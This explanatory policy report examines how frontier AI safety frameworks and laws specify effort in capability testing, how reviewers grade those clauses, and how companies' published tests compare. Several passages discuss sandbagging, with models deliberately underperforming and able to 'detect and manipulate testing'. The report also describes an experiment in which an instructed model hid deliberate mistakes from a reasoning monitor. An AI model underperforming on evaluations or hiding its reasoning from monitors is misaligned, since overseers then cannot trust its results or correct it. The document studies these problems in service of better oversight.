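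Anthropic makes no promise about sandbagging in the main sections of version 3.4, although it has developed tests of whether models can sandbag. It acknowledges the problem when discussing misaligned systems, where it declines to give guarantees about a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". It also recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers across the industry carefully consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety, but it does not promise to do so itself.

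Anthropic's closest thing to a commitment on deliberate underperformance is its plan for models that can automate research. Anthropic says it will systematically assess these models' tendencies, study their internal workings and test its own auditing methods. It also wants external reviewers to know how evaluations can mislead, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Such a reviewer might well spot an unconvincing low score, but Anthropic doesn't have to commission a review of every report.

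Google DeepMind's elicitation clause doesn't specify what testers should do if a model underperforms on purpose. A team could count fine-tuning against sandbagging as one of the clause's "other augmentations", but the company hasn't promised to do that fine-tuning.

### What the state laws leave out

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they check for sandbagging. A promise to check would bind Anthropic in California if it appeared in the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, which dates from December 2025.

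The rules on critical safety incidents come closer to covering deliberate underperformance, because they can apply to a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The exemption for tests designed to bring out deception wouldn't apply to a biology test, so a developer that caught its model underperforming on purpose in one might have to report it. The developer could argue that a capability test is neither a control nor monitoring, and it isn't clear which reading is right.

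This duty begins only once a developer has evidence of deception, so it gives no one a reason to look for deception. The ban on misleading statements might be more useful if a developer published a sandbagged score and left out a higher one it had obtained by fine-tuning.

### Whether "minimise" is a duty of effort or of result

In the Code, "minimise" is best read as a demanding duty of effort. Signatories promise to use techniques that minimise the risk of deception, but they do not guarantee that no deception will occur. A company that missed a sandbagging model despite using the best available methods would not have broken this clause, but one that never looked for sandbagging would have, even if its model had performed to its full ability in every test.

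The Code offers some support for a stricter reading. Internal validity requires results that are "as accurate as scientifically possible", and a score 25 points too low is not accurate. But the word "possible" limits the requirement to what testers can do, and no method described here can rule out every kind of sandbagging. Signatories should account for the remaining doubt in the safety margin they have to add.

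A duty of effort can still be demanding. If two state-of-the-art techniques catch different kinds of sandbagging, a signatory that uses only the one that takes less effort has left a risk it could have reduced. It would need a good reason for doing so, such as that the model's capabilities are far below any dangerous level.

The most direct evidence a developer could offer is a comparison of the model's scores before and after fine-tuning on correct answers. If the score rose from 45% to 47%, sandbagging would be a less likely explanation for the low result. If it rose to 69%, the developer should normally use the higher figure, whether the training revealed the ability or taught it, if a relevant attacker could do the same training.

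The developer could also test its detection methods on known cases. One team would train some copies of the model to underperform and mix them with ordinary copies. A second team, not told which were which, would try to identify the underperforming ones. If it caught all 20 of 20 independent cases, the developer could say with 95% confidence that its methods catch at least 86% of cases of that kind. Le and colleagues' results suggest testing several kinds of underperformance, since a method that catches one kind may miss another. The ordinary copies would show how often the methods raise a false alarm.

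To check for evaluation awareness, the developer could make a test more like real use and see whether the score changes. Comparing runs in which the model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't would give weaker evidence, because Opus 4.6 rarely mentioned its suspicions. The Code already suggests documenting how a test environment differs from the real world. If the AI Office asked how a signatory had minimised deception, these records would be a much better answer than a statement that testers had seen no sign of deception.

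## How have outside reviewers judged the wording?

Outside reviewers have mostly judged frontier safety policies as a whole, and effort clauses are a small part of what they review. The most detailed scores for the clauses come from SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. Its researchers gave OpenAI's clause 90%, Anthropic's and Microsoft's 75%, and five companies 0%. Some of these scores are out of date because Anthropic has dropped its clause and Meta has greatly expanded its own.

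### Counting commitments

METR first compared policies in August 2024, when it reviewed those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three included commitments on elicitation. By December 2025, seven of twelve policies did. The share fell because several newer policies left the subject out, while the original three companies still had their clauses.

METR records only whether a commitment is present, so two readers would probably arrive at almost the same count. But the count doesn't change when a clause gets weaker. If Anthropic had changed "demonstrate" to "try to show", the total would still have been seven.

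The quotations that METR collected are more useful than the count because readers can compare the clauses directly. METR also printed the EU Code's elicitation standard below them as relevant regulatory guidance. It quoted California's SB 53 in other parts of the comparison, such as the one on capability thresholds, but not in the part on elicitation. This is consistent with the law, which doesn't specify how hard developers must test.

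METR has not graded the Code's wording. Its August 2025 sample framework draws mainly on the Code, but METR cautions that the sample does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

### An early proposal for grading

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed seven criteria with 21 indicators and a grading scale from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). They wanted governments, researchers and civil society to do the grading, because companies should not "grade their own homework". They did not apply the rubric to any company, so they did not judge the wording of any effort clause.

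They group the criteria into effectiveness, adherence and assurance, and suggest that graders might multiply the three scores instead of averaging them, which would make weak testing count for more. For example, a policy that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 has a higher average than one that scores 0.6 on all three (0.67 against 0.6), but a lower product (0.16 against 0.22).

Multiplying the category scores suits safety policies because their parts depend on one another. Excellent safeguards do little good if a company's tests are too weak to reveal that the model needs them. The formula Alaga and colleagues sketch gives each category a weight, but the weights would not affect the ranking, since they multiply every company's result by the same number. Graders who wanted one category to matter more would have to raise its score to a power.

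### SaferAI's scores for the effort clauses

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the same twelve companies on 65 criteria. Each score is 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. For the criteria that include elicitation, one researcher gave the first scores and two others checked them for consistency between companies.

To do well on elicitation, a policy must justify why the company's methods would put an upper bound on what relevant attackers could get from the model, given their resources. It must also give details of those methods, such as the amount of computing power used for fine-tuning.

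| Company | SaferAI's score for elicitation | Effort wording since the version scored |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | Unchanged, but its document for regulators says less |
| Anthropic | 75% | Dropped in February 2026 |
| Microsoft | 75% | Almost unchanged in February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | Inference compute added in April 2026 |
| Meta | 50% | Scaffolds, token budgets and reporting of effort added in April 2026 |
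| G42 | 50% | May have changed since December 2025 |
| Amazon | 25% | Apparently unchanged |
| xAI | 0% | Two new policies, the latest still without an effort clause |
| NVIDIA, Magic, Naver, Cohere | 0% | May have changed since December 2025 |

Stelling and colleagues mention Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, but they scored version 2.2 because their assessment had already closed. On their scale, 10% means a policy barely acknowledges a subject. A promise to "put significant effort into investigating" risk, without specifying an attacker or techniques, would probably get 10% at most. Meta's new text would probably score above 50%, since it includes the kind of detail the criterion requires. SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), so its current scores may reflect some of these changes.

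OpenAI's score of 90% is hard to reconcile with the criterion, which calls for an upper bound, because OpenAI describes its results as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Stelling and colleagues praise the company for outlining several elicitation strategies "with nuance and expertise". They note that Anthropic and Microsoft gave no "quantitative specifics", but OpenAI gave none either. OpenAI's clause is more detailed than the other two, so it may deserve the highest score of the three, but a score of 90% suggests that almost nothing is missing.

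The three scores of 50% also cover quite different promises, such as G42's firm list of techniques and Google DeepMind's looser aim of using appropriate scaffolding. Neither clause mentions attackers, although the criterion is about matching them. The scale has no steps between 25% and 50% or between 50% and 75%, so graders had little room to separate these promises.

The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its policy. This connection doesn't seem to have spared G42 criticism, since Stelling and colleagues list the lack of justification for its evaluation methods as a weakness. But the connection is relevant when comparing G42 with Google DeepMind.

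### Criticism of elicitation and criticism of everything else

Overall scores were much lower than elicitation scores, with a median of 18% compared with 37.5%, even though the elicitation scores included five zeros. Effort clauses were therefore one of the better parts of these policies. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. A company that adopted the best wording of any competitor on every criterion would still have scored only 51%.

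Most of SaferAI's harsher criticism therefore concerns other subjects. No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, and hardly any had a process for discovering new kinds of risk. Only Anthropic clearly had an executive responsible for overseeing risk decisions. A company could correct all of these problems without putting more effort into testing its models.

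Two of the lower-scoring subjects affect elicitation. The first is whether a policy explains how it accounts for improvements after training, for example by stating the size of a safety margin. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with 50% each. The second is whether a company tracks changes outside the model, such as attackers becoming more skilled or elicitation becoming cheaper. Google DeepMind scored 50% and Meta 25%, and no other company scored more than 10%. A test that matches an attacker's resources today may not match them a year later, so a finding can soon become unreliable even if the policy has a good effort clause.

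In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, argues that the companies' policies fall short of the basic standards for risk assessment in mature fields. It examined five documents, including Anthropic's policy from March 2025, OpenAI's from December 2023 and Google DeepMind's from February 2025. All three companies have since replaced those versions. MIRI objects to the companies' whole strategy for catastrophic risk, so stronger effort clauses alone would probably not satisfy it.

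Reviews of the law are similarly general. Stanford Law School gave SB 53 a low score and CSET praised the EU Code's safety chapter, but both were judging the texts as a whole. Schmitz's work on "state of the art" comes closer to a legal assessment of the Code's elicitation standard, but it covers the phrase across many fields of law.

### How little an effort clause adds to an overall grade

Stelling and colleagues give their four main subjects equal weight. Elicitation counts for 30% of a group of criteria on monitoring capabilities. That group counts for 40% of one half of risk treatment, which is one of the four subjects. The weight of elicitation in the overall score is therefore:

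0.25 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.015, or 1.5%

If Anthropic's elicitation score fell from 75% to zero and nothing else changed, its overall score would fall by about 1.1 percentage points, from 34% to 33%. Someone who followed only the overall score could easily miss it if the company dropped its promise to match a realistic attacker.

Even the score for monitoring capabilities can be a misleading guide to a company's elicitation commitments. Naver made no elicitation commitment but got 23% in that group, close to Google DeepMind's 24%, because it promised to test often. OpenAI had the best elicitation score but got only 36% for the group, compared with 64% for Anthropic, partly because OpenAI scored zero for how often it would repeat its tests.

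Frequent testing is valuable, but it does little to make up for weak testing. If a model always refuses a dangerous request, repeating the same plain prompt every three months will produce the same refusal each time. A weighted average treats the frequency of testing and the effort put into it as interchangeable. Alaga and colleagues' multiplication would reduce this problem.

The Future of Life Institute instead has a panel of seven experts grade companies for its index, whose July 2026 edition covers nine companies. Not every expert grades every subject. For published frameworks, the experts judge how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk, a structure that comes from SaferAI. The institute sets no fixed weights, so each expert decides what matters most. Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

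The institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026, late enough to include the new policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not xAI's text of 30 June. The index has a separate indicator for elicitation in its part on the tests companies report, but does not grade it separately in its part on published frameworks.

Anthropic had the best grade in every subject in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December. Seven months later it still had the best grade for its framework, even though it had since removed its effort clause, a promise to match an attacker's resources. The institute criticises the rewritten framework for weakening Anthropic's commitment to pause. Its main recommendations to the company include restoring that commitment and replacing qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, but not restoring the effort clause.

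Overall, the institute judges that companies have published fuller frameworks with "weak teeth". It says the frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. It recommends measurable thresholds to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Such thresholds would make effort clauses more important, because a second attempt or a better prompt could raise a model's score past the threshold, as with Magic's benchmark trigger.

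The index lists the top companies in nearly the same order as SaferAI, except that Google DeepMind and Meta are swapped. This is weaker confirmation than a fully independent review would give, because the institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and some of its evidence, though its own panel did the grading.

### Promises in documents the reviewers didn't score

Reviewers' grades can leave out commitments on elicitation that a company has made outside the document being graded. SaferAI gave Amazon 25% and gave xAI and Cohere 0%, although all three have accepted the EU Code's elicitation standard. Mistral has accepted it too, but the Future of Life Institute gave it an F because it has no published framework. These low marks are still fair as judgments of what the public can read.

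Anthropic's score is harder to interpret because, when SaferAI assessed it, the company had both a voluntary policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework from December 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. But California can enforce promises in the framework, so the score is weak evidence of how much effort the state could require from Anthropic.

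Neither review tests whether a company complies with the law. The Future of Life Institute gave its panel the relevant parts of the EU Code and of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, but only as background. Stelling and colleagues noticed that their criteria resemble parts of the Code and suggested that later work could match the two. A policy might do well in a review and badly under the law, or the reverse. For example, a signatory could use the single line on elicitation from METR's sample framework in its public summary and give the AI Office the details in a Model Report. SaferAI's graders would see no mention of an attacker or of amounts of computing power, and would probably give it a low score.

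### Where the reviewers disagree

METR and SaferAI differ on whether a company has to name its techniques. METR counted Amazon's "maximal capability evaluations" as a commitment, even though the passage it quoted named no techniques. SaferAI gave the same policy 25%. It appears to give about half marks for a list of techniques, and more only if the company links them to an attacker's resources. SaferAI's approach is better for judging how strong a commitment is, because a list alone doesn't specify how much effort the company must make.

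In its criterion, SaferAI assumes that the right standard is what an attacker could do. The UK's AI Security Institute points out that attackers may differ widely in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. SaferAI still gave Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, though neither had specified an attacker's budget.

MIRI raises the problem that an AI model might subvert its own assessment by sandbagging, whereas in mature fields the system under assessment "cannot actively subvert the assessment itself". Testing with an attacker's budget, however large, cannot solve this. SaferAI's criterion covers sandbagging only briefly, giving tests on a fine-tuned or helpful-only model as an example of how to remove its effect. The EU Code, by contrast, has a separate requirement on deception.

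Reviewers also disagree about OpenAI's statement that its results are only a lower bound. SaferAI scored the clause containing it at 90%, while the LessWrong critic of OpenAI's framework specifically objected to it. The critic's view fits SaferAI's own criterion better than that score does, since the critic and SaferAI both ask for an upper bound.

Reviewers disagree less about vagueness than one might expect from the scores. Stelling and colleagues mark down phrases such as "we may consider" because outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept such a promise, but they accept that flexibility may be practical while the science is uncertain. The AI Security Institute treats the more intuitive and creative parts of elicitation as "evolving norms" that its staff develop through practice. Because these norms are still changing, policies have good reason not to prescribe how testers write their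 prompts, but this doesn't justify leaving out the attacker's resources.

### How companies changed their texts

None of the later revisions to effort clauses is clearly a response to a reviewer. Meta now commits to reporting the time and resources it spends on elicitation, which is close to what SaferAI had asked for, but new laws were also pushing companies to publish more detail. Google DeepMind added inference compute after AISI and others had published evidence that it was important.

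Stelling and colleagues compared earlier versions of two companies' policies. In August 2025, xAI replaced its February draft with a policy that changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. They also found that Google DeepMind weakened five parts of its policy between versions 2.0 and 3.0, including its definitions of dangerous capabilities but not its elicitation clause.

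The reviewers object more to the lack of explanation than to the changes themselves. They contrast these revisions with Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which the company explained publicly at length. That explanation is an improvement in openness, but its main argument, which GovAI describes as a collective action problem, concerns the commitment to pause more than the effort clause.

### How reliable the grades are

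Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people might disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. They discussed the scores until little disagreement remained, but in describing their method they don't say how often the graders agreed at first. To make up for this, they published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can challenge any they think are wrong.

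The paper reports some scores inconsistently. It gives G42's internal audit score as 10% and 25% in different parts of the text and as 50% in the full table. The elicitation scores are the same in the text and the table, but the inconsistent audit scores are a reason not to read much into a difference of one step on the scale, such as between Anthropic's 75% and OpenAI's 90%.

The Future of Life Institute averages its experts' grades and keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the panel agreed. An average of B could come from four Bs or from two As and two Cs.

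A useful measure of agreement would have to leave out the policies that are easy to score. If two people scored the twelve policies independently, they would probably both give zero to the five with no elicitation commitment. If they also agreed on three of the other seven, they would have agreed on 67% of all the policies but only 43% of those with a commitment to grade.

Even if reviewers agreed perfectly about a policy's wording, that would not show that the company follows it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. They also found that companies outside the five leading developers had the best score on 24 of the 65 criteria. One explanation they offer is that ambitious promises are easier to make when a company's models are further from the frontier. A company may also test much harder than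 its policy requires and get no credit for it in a review of the wording.

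## Do the tests that companies report match the wording?

The published tests mostly fit the companies' own effort clauses, though the clauses leave so much open that they are easy to satisfy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now describe many of the tools, scaffolds and repeated attempts they use to look for dangerous capabilities. They disclose much less about token budgets, and there is little sign that they fine-tune models to improve them at dangerous tasks.

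### What developers disclosed in 2025

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' test reports with Appendix 3.2, the part of the EU Code that contains the elicitation standard. It found elicitation techniques in the reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none in those from Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported flexible token limits in its hacking tests and results over five attempts in a long virology test. It rewrote biology prompts after analysing the model's failures, and used a helpful-only version of the model in its tests on weapons.

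For GPT-5, OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at each hacking challenge. It also mentioned scaffolding, prompting and custom post-training (further training, for example to produce a "helpful-only" version that rarely refuses requests). It did not specify which tests used which technique, so a low score is hard to interpret. If OpenAI had used a helpful-only model in biology but not in hacking, refusals could have lowered the hacking score without readers knowing.

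Google DeepMind gave the most numbers. It allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 attempts in hacking tests and 50 in tests of deception. In tests of AI research, it ran the model either 43 times for 45 minutes each or 16 times for two hours each, which is about 32 hours in total either way.

The institute looked at what companies explained in public, so a blank entry in this comparison doesn't prove that a company tested badly. A signatory of the EU Code could have described its methods only to the AI Office.

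### What changed by July 2026

The Future of Life Institute repeated the exercise in July 2026 with newer models and added the French developer Mistral. Five of the nine developers now reported at least one technique. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral reported none, although Mistral has signed the Code.

Meta had improved most. For its model Muse Spark, it published results for one to 30 attempts on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, so readers can see how much the extra attempts helped. It also used helpful-only versions of the model in biology and social engineering tests. But its hacking tests used what the institute calls a simple agent with a command line and Python, which may fall short of the task-optimised scaffold Meta promises in its framework. This matters because Meta rated the model's cyber risk as only moderate.

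Meta ran its most sensitive biology tests on isolated computers without external tools and called the results a lower-bound estimate. It still concluded that it could not rule out high risk, so better tools would not have changed that rating.

xAI reported using versions of Grok 4.1 with safeguards removed, and nothing else. This does fix one problem with its 2025 policy, whose limits a model could pass by refusing to answer.

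### Three test reports against three clauses

The table compares one model from each of the three leading companies. The information on OpenAI comes from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September. The information on Anthropic and Google DeepMind comes from the Future of Life Institute's summaries. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so those two companies may have changed their methods since.

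| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 per Cybench challenge, 5 per Firefox flaw | No count in the summary | 4 or 5 on some hacking benchmarks |
| Token budget | None in the summary | None in the summary | Scores plotted against tokens on one benchmark, with a cap |
| Tools | Biology software, search, a hacking test environment | Command line, Python, web search | Code, web search, biology models, up to 64 subagents |
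| Helpful-only version | Biology and AI research | None in the summary | Tests for the Critical level in biology |
| Fine-tuning to add skill | None in the summary | None in the summary | None described |

### Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic's current clause requires only "significant effort", and its testing of Opus 4.7 surely meets that. In biology, Anthropic gave the model specialised tools, tested several versions, including helpful-only ones, and had nine biologists and two chemists try to get dangerous help from it. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had also run a trial comparing people working with and without the model, but it did not run one for Opus 4.7.

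The old promise to match a realistic attacker would have been harder to meet. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 did not reach its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, partly because experts had to give it "significant guidance" in catastrophic scenarios. But the attacker in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy is a well-funded team that includes recent PhDs, which could provide a lot of guidance. The experts also reported weaknesses that guidance might not fix, such as shallow protocols and overconfidence about whether a synthesis would work.

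For known weapons, Anthropic found it hard to be confident either way and kept stronger safeguards. Better elicitation would have made little practical difference there.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic ran its hacking tests on Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning switched off, though the model could write down its thoughts through a separate tool. An attacker would have no reason to accept that limit. The limit hardly mattered on Cybench, because the model already solved 96% of challenges on an average attempt. Opus 4.7 had more room to improve on a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, where it did far worse than Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

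During training, Anthropic had also experimented with reducing the model's hacking ability. Someone who stole the weights could try to restore that ability by fine-tuning, but the summary doesn't mention a test of how well this would work. Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for hacking, so not running such a test would not violate the policy.

For automated AI research, Anthropic relied on the pace of progress and its staff's judgement of whether the model could replace them. It also ran task-based tests but did not base its conclusion on them. The institute praises Anthropic's "strong elicitation" in this area, but the quality of those tests affected the result less than it would have under a policy based on test scores.

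### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google DeepMind promises to "seek to apply" appropriate scaffolding and inference compute. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in every area of risk with Deep Think, a mode that uses more computing power. It also ran the hacking tests without Deep Think, and the model did significantly better. A tester who used only Deep Think, assuming that more computing power gives better results, would have underestimated the model's hacking ability. Without Deep Think, Gemini 3.1 Pro crossed the company's alert threshold for cyberattacks but stayed below the main threshold.

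The scaffold for hacking was also a serious attempt. It was a custom program that made the model plan in stages and let it run commands on Linux and Windows. The scaffold for AI research is harder to defend. Google DeepMind made minimal changes to one that METR had developed for a 2024 benchmark, and dropped two of the benchmark's seven tasks because they needed internet access. Under its clause, the company aims to assess the systems people are likely to build, and by 2026 many of those would have been coding agents with internet access.

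Some of these details come from Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro, which the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card refers readers to. The company also changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests, but it described the changes.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's clause calls for the highest-capability settings, a version that rarely refuses and the best scaffolds available.

In its hacking tests, OpenAI came close to doing all of this. Its experts gave Astra the source code of a browser and an operating-system kernel, standard research tools, web access, the "Ultra" reasoning setting and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the job). They did not let anyone suggest ideas to it, which suits the Critical threshold because that threshold concerns what the model can do without human help.

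Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It broke into the kernel within 12 hours. These results supported OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached the Critical level.

OpenAI has not always tested the highest settings. In 2025 it decided not to rerun its safety tests on the version of GPT-5 that uses parallel test-time compute, because it considered the existing results strong proxies.

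Refusals were a bigger problem in biology. To check whether Astra had reached the High level, OpenAI reported the scores both unadjusted and with every refusal counted as correct.

| Test | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge about biological threats | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
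| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The correction moved the model above the threshold on the third test. That test has only 60 questions, and the two scores differ by the equivalent of 16 questions.

This method is cautious, but it becomes less informative as a model refuses more questions, since a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI attributes some large jumps in Astra's corrected scores mostly to the model's safety training. Running these tests on a helpful-only model, as the clause suggests, would have shown how many of the refused questions Astra could answer, though OpenAI treated Astra as High anyway.

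The method also corrects only for refusals. A wrong answer still counts as wrong even if a better prompt would have produced the right one, so the corrected score isn't an upper bound on what an attacker could get.

OpenAI did use a helpful-only model when testing for the more severe Critical level in biology. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, the helpful-only model scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60. On a test of predicting whether coronaviruses can enter cells, the helpful-only model scored higher, with 0.45 to the ordinary one's 0.42, against a threshold of 0.75. Removing refusals doesn't always raise a score, so it was sensible to test both versions and count the higher result.

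On a test of choosing which proteins will bind to a target, both versions of Astra scored 0%, while the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. OpenAI retired the test, explaining that some earlier versions of the model had worked out from a file setting that each problem had only one right answer. That flaw would tend to raise scores, so it doesn't explain the 0% results, which should have prompted more questions. OpenAI didn't use this test to decide the rating, because it had already chosen four others for that purpose.

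OpenAI's tests match its clause least well in AI self-improvement, where it found Astra to be below the High level. For a test based on machine-learning competitions, OpenAI produced strong reference solutions using a harness (software that runs the model) with extra test-time compute. It then scored Astra's work without that harness. This is a reasonable way to build a scale, but it means OpenAI reported results from a weaker set-up than the one it had. On another test, in which the model improves a smaller model, OpenAI cut the time limit from ten hours to five.

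Longer runs might not have changed Astra's rating. But only 75 days later, on 17 November, OpenAI launched its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and rated it High for self-improvement (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). The two are different models, so the earlier finding may well have been right, but Astra was probably close enough to the threshold for the testers' effort to matter.

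OpenAI repeats its policy's caveat about lower bounds in the system card. It also tested whether Astra could sandbag without getting caught. When OpenAI told the model to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide this, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it sandbagged in the real tests, but OpenAI concluded that if Astra did sandbag, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

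### When outsiders got different results

Irregular, the security firm that had worked with AISI on token budgets, found less hacking ability in Astra than OpenAI's own experts did. According to OpenAI, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target (one with all its protections in place), while OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into a hardened kernel and the official release of a browser. OpenAI would have had a much weaker case for the Critical rating with Irregular's tests alone.

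Irregular tested without access to the public internet, while OpenAI gave the model web access and dozens of subagents for many hours. The targets also differed, and OpenAI does not give Irregular's time limits or token budgets, so readers can't tell which difference mattered most.

Irregular's tests still showed a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on hard challenges involving real software and hardware rose from 17% to 39%, though neither model solved any in the hardest group. On a set of ten long attack scenarios, Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average but solved nine of the ten at least once, so a report could truthfully give the result as either 59% or 90%.

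SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, got a result close to OpenAI's on what appears to be the same set of virology questions. It reported 57.8% after leaving out the questions that Astra refused. OpenAI's two figures, 55.8% and 63.1%, imply that Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions. Leaving those out would give 55.8 ÷ 92.7, or about 60%. Most of the gap between 57.8% and 63.1% therefore comes from how each side counted refusals.

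SecureBio found more progress than OpenAI did when it gave the model longer practical tasks. A helpful-only version of Astra reproduced biological AI models from published papers at 83% of their original performance, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that could design usable proteins within the limits of its task. OpenAI's own test of designing virus shells for gene therapy showed no improvement (0.528 against 0.529). The tests measure different skills, so their results don't contradict each other, but someone who read only OpenAI's result could think that biological ability hadn't improved.

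The largest recent outside result supports OpenAI's rating. In December, the AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. That is the right way to measure ability, but it makes the result a poor guide to what an ordinary user can do.

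GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the quickest of which cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). If the runs were independent, AISI could say with 95% confidence that the model succeeds at least 78% of the time on this network. But nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. Testers can overestimate a model's capabilities as well as underestimate them, and this mistake would have inflated the results of every run in the same way.

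AISI's tests of Claude Mythos show how a result can change between versions of one model. An early version completed *The Last Ones*, a simulated network, in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version completed it in 6 of 10, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported. With so few attempts, the later version would do at least this much better about 18% of the time even if the two were equally able. But the later version also completed a harder industrial network in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed that network, so a real improvement is more likely.

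Each of these attempts had a budget of 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that limit. AISI's estimates of how quickly hacking ability is growing assume only 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A fixed low limit is useful for comparing models over time, but AISI's own work on token budgets shows that it understates what the models can do.

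The effect of the set-up is even clearer on a harmless benchmark. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the ARC Prize organisation measured Astra at 63% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model learns unfamiliar environments, and at 99% with a new harness. OpenAI advertised 99.9% in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. A developer has a commercial reason to find the best harness for a test like this one, but not for a test of dangerous capabilities.

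### Limited time and secret methods

Companies and outside testers often work to short deadlines. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an unusually clear timeline. SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions of the model on 6 November and sent its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch.

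That is 15 weekdays from first access to final report, and only six with the updated versions. The EU Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests. SecureBio already had its benchmarks, so it may have needed less time than a team starting from nothing. It also found that an early version, with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, rarely refused to help evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request.

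AISI had less success with Astra in September. It studied how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning but could not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent, and it reported that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each given outsiders at most two to three weeks of continuous access before a release. Both companies also limited how many attempts testers could make by capping their requests, though at a higher level than for customers.

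Secrecy is the other common explanation, and two of OpenAI's decisions to withhold details are easy to defend. It withheld the names of the products Astra had broken into, their detailed configurations and how the attacks worked, because the owners might not have fixed the flaws yet. It also shared its detailed scenarios for biological attacks with some trusted outsiders but not the public.

But the same reasons don't justify hiding how much effort went into a test. An attacker learns very little from the fact that a model had ten attempts or 50 million tokens, and Meta published its number of attempts without revealing anything dangerous. AISI already publishes roughly what attacks cost, and anyone with access to a model can estimate it, so disclosing a test's budget would tell criminals little new.

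Outside tests produce new scores but don't check how the company got its own. The Future of Life Institute looked for developers that had hired independent experts to verify their internal tests and their interpretation of the results, and found none among the nine developers. Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will check whether a company has met its obligations under the state's law, which include following its own framework, even if that framework promises little effort to find a model's capabilities.

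## How could effort be specified so that outsiders can check it?

Outsiders can check a number, a log or a dated plan, but can only argue about what a phrase such as "significant effort" means. Proposals for making effort checkable would therefore have developers put more in writing, either by making promises before testing or by keeping a record afterwards. The figures in this table are invented.

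| Proposal | What a developer would write down |
|---|---|
| Minimum budget | At least 10 attempts per task, 50 million tokens per attempt, 200 hours of expert time and one fine-tuning run |
| Record of score against effort | The score at three or more budgets, and the rule for when to stop |
| Margin for later improvement | 10 points added to the score, and a date when the result expires |
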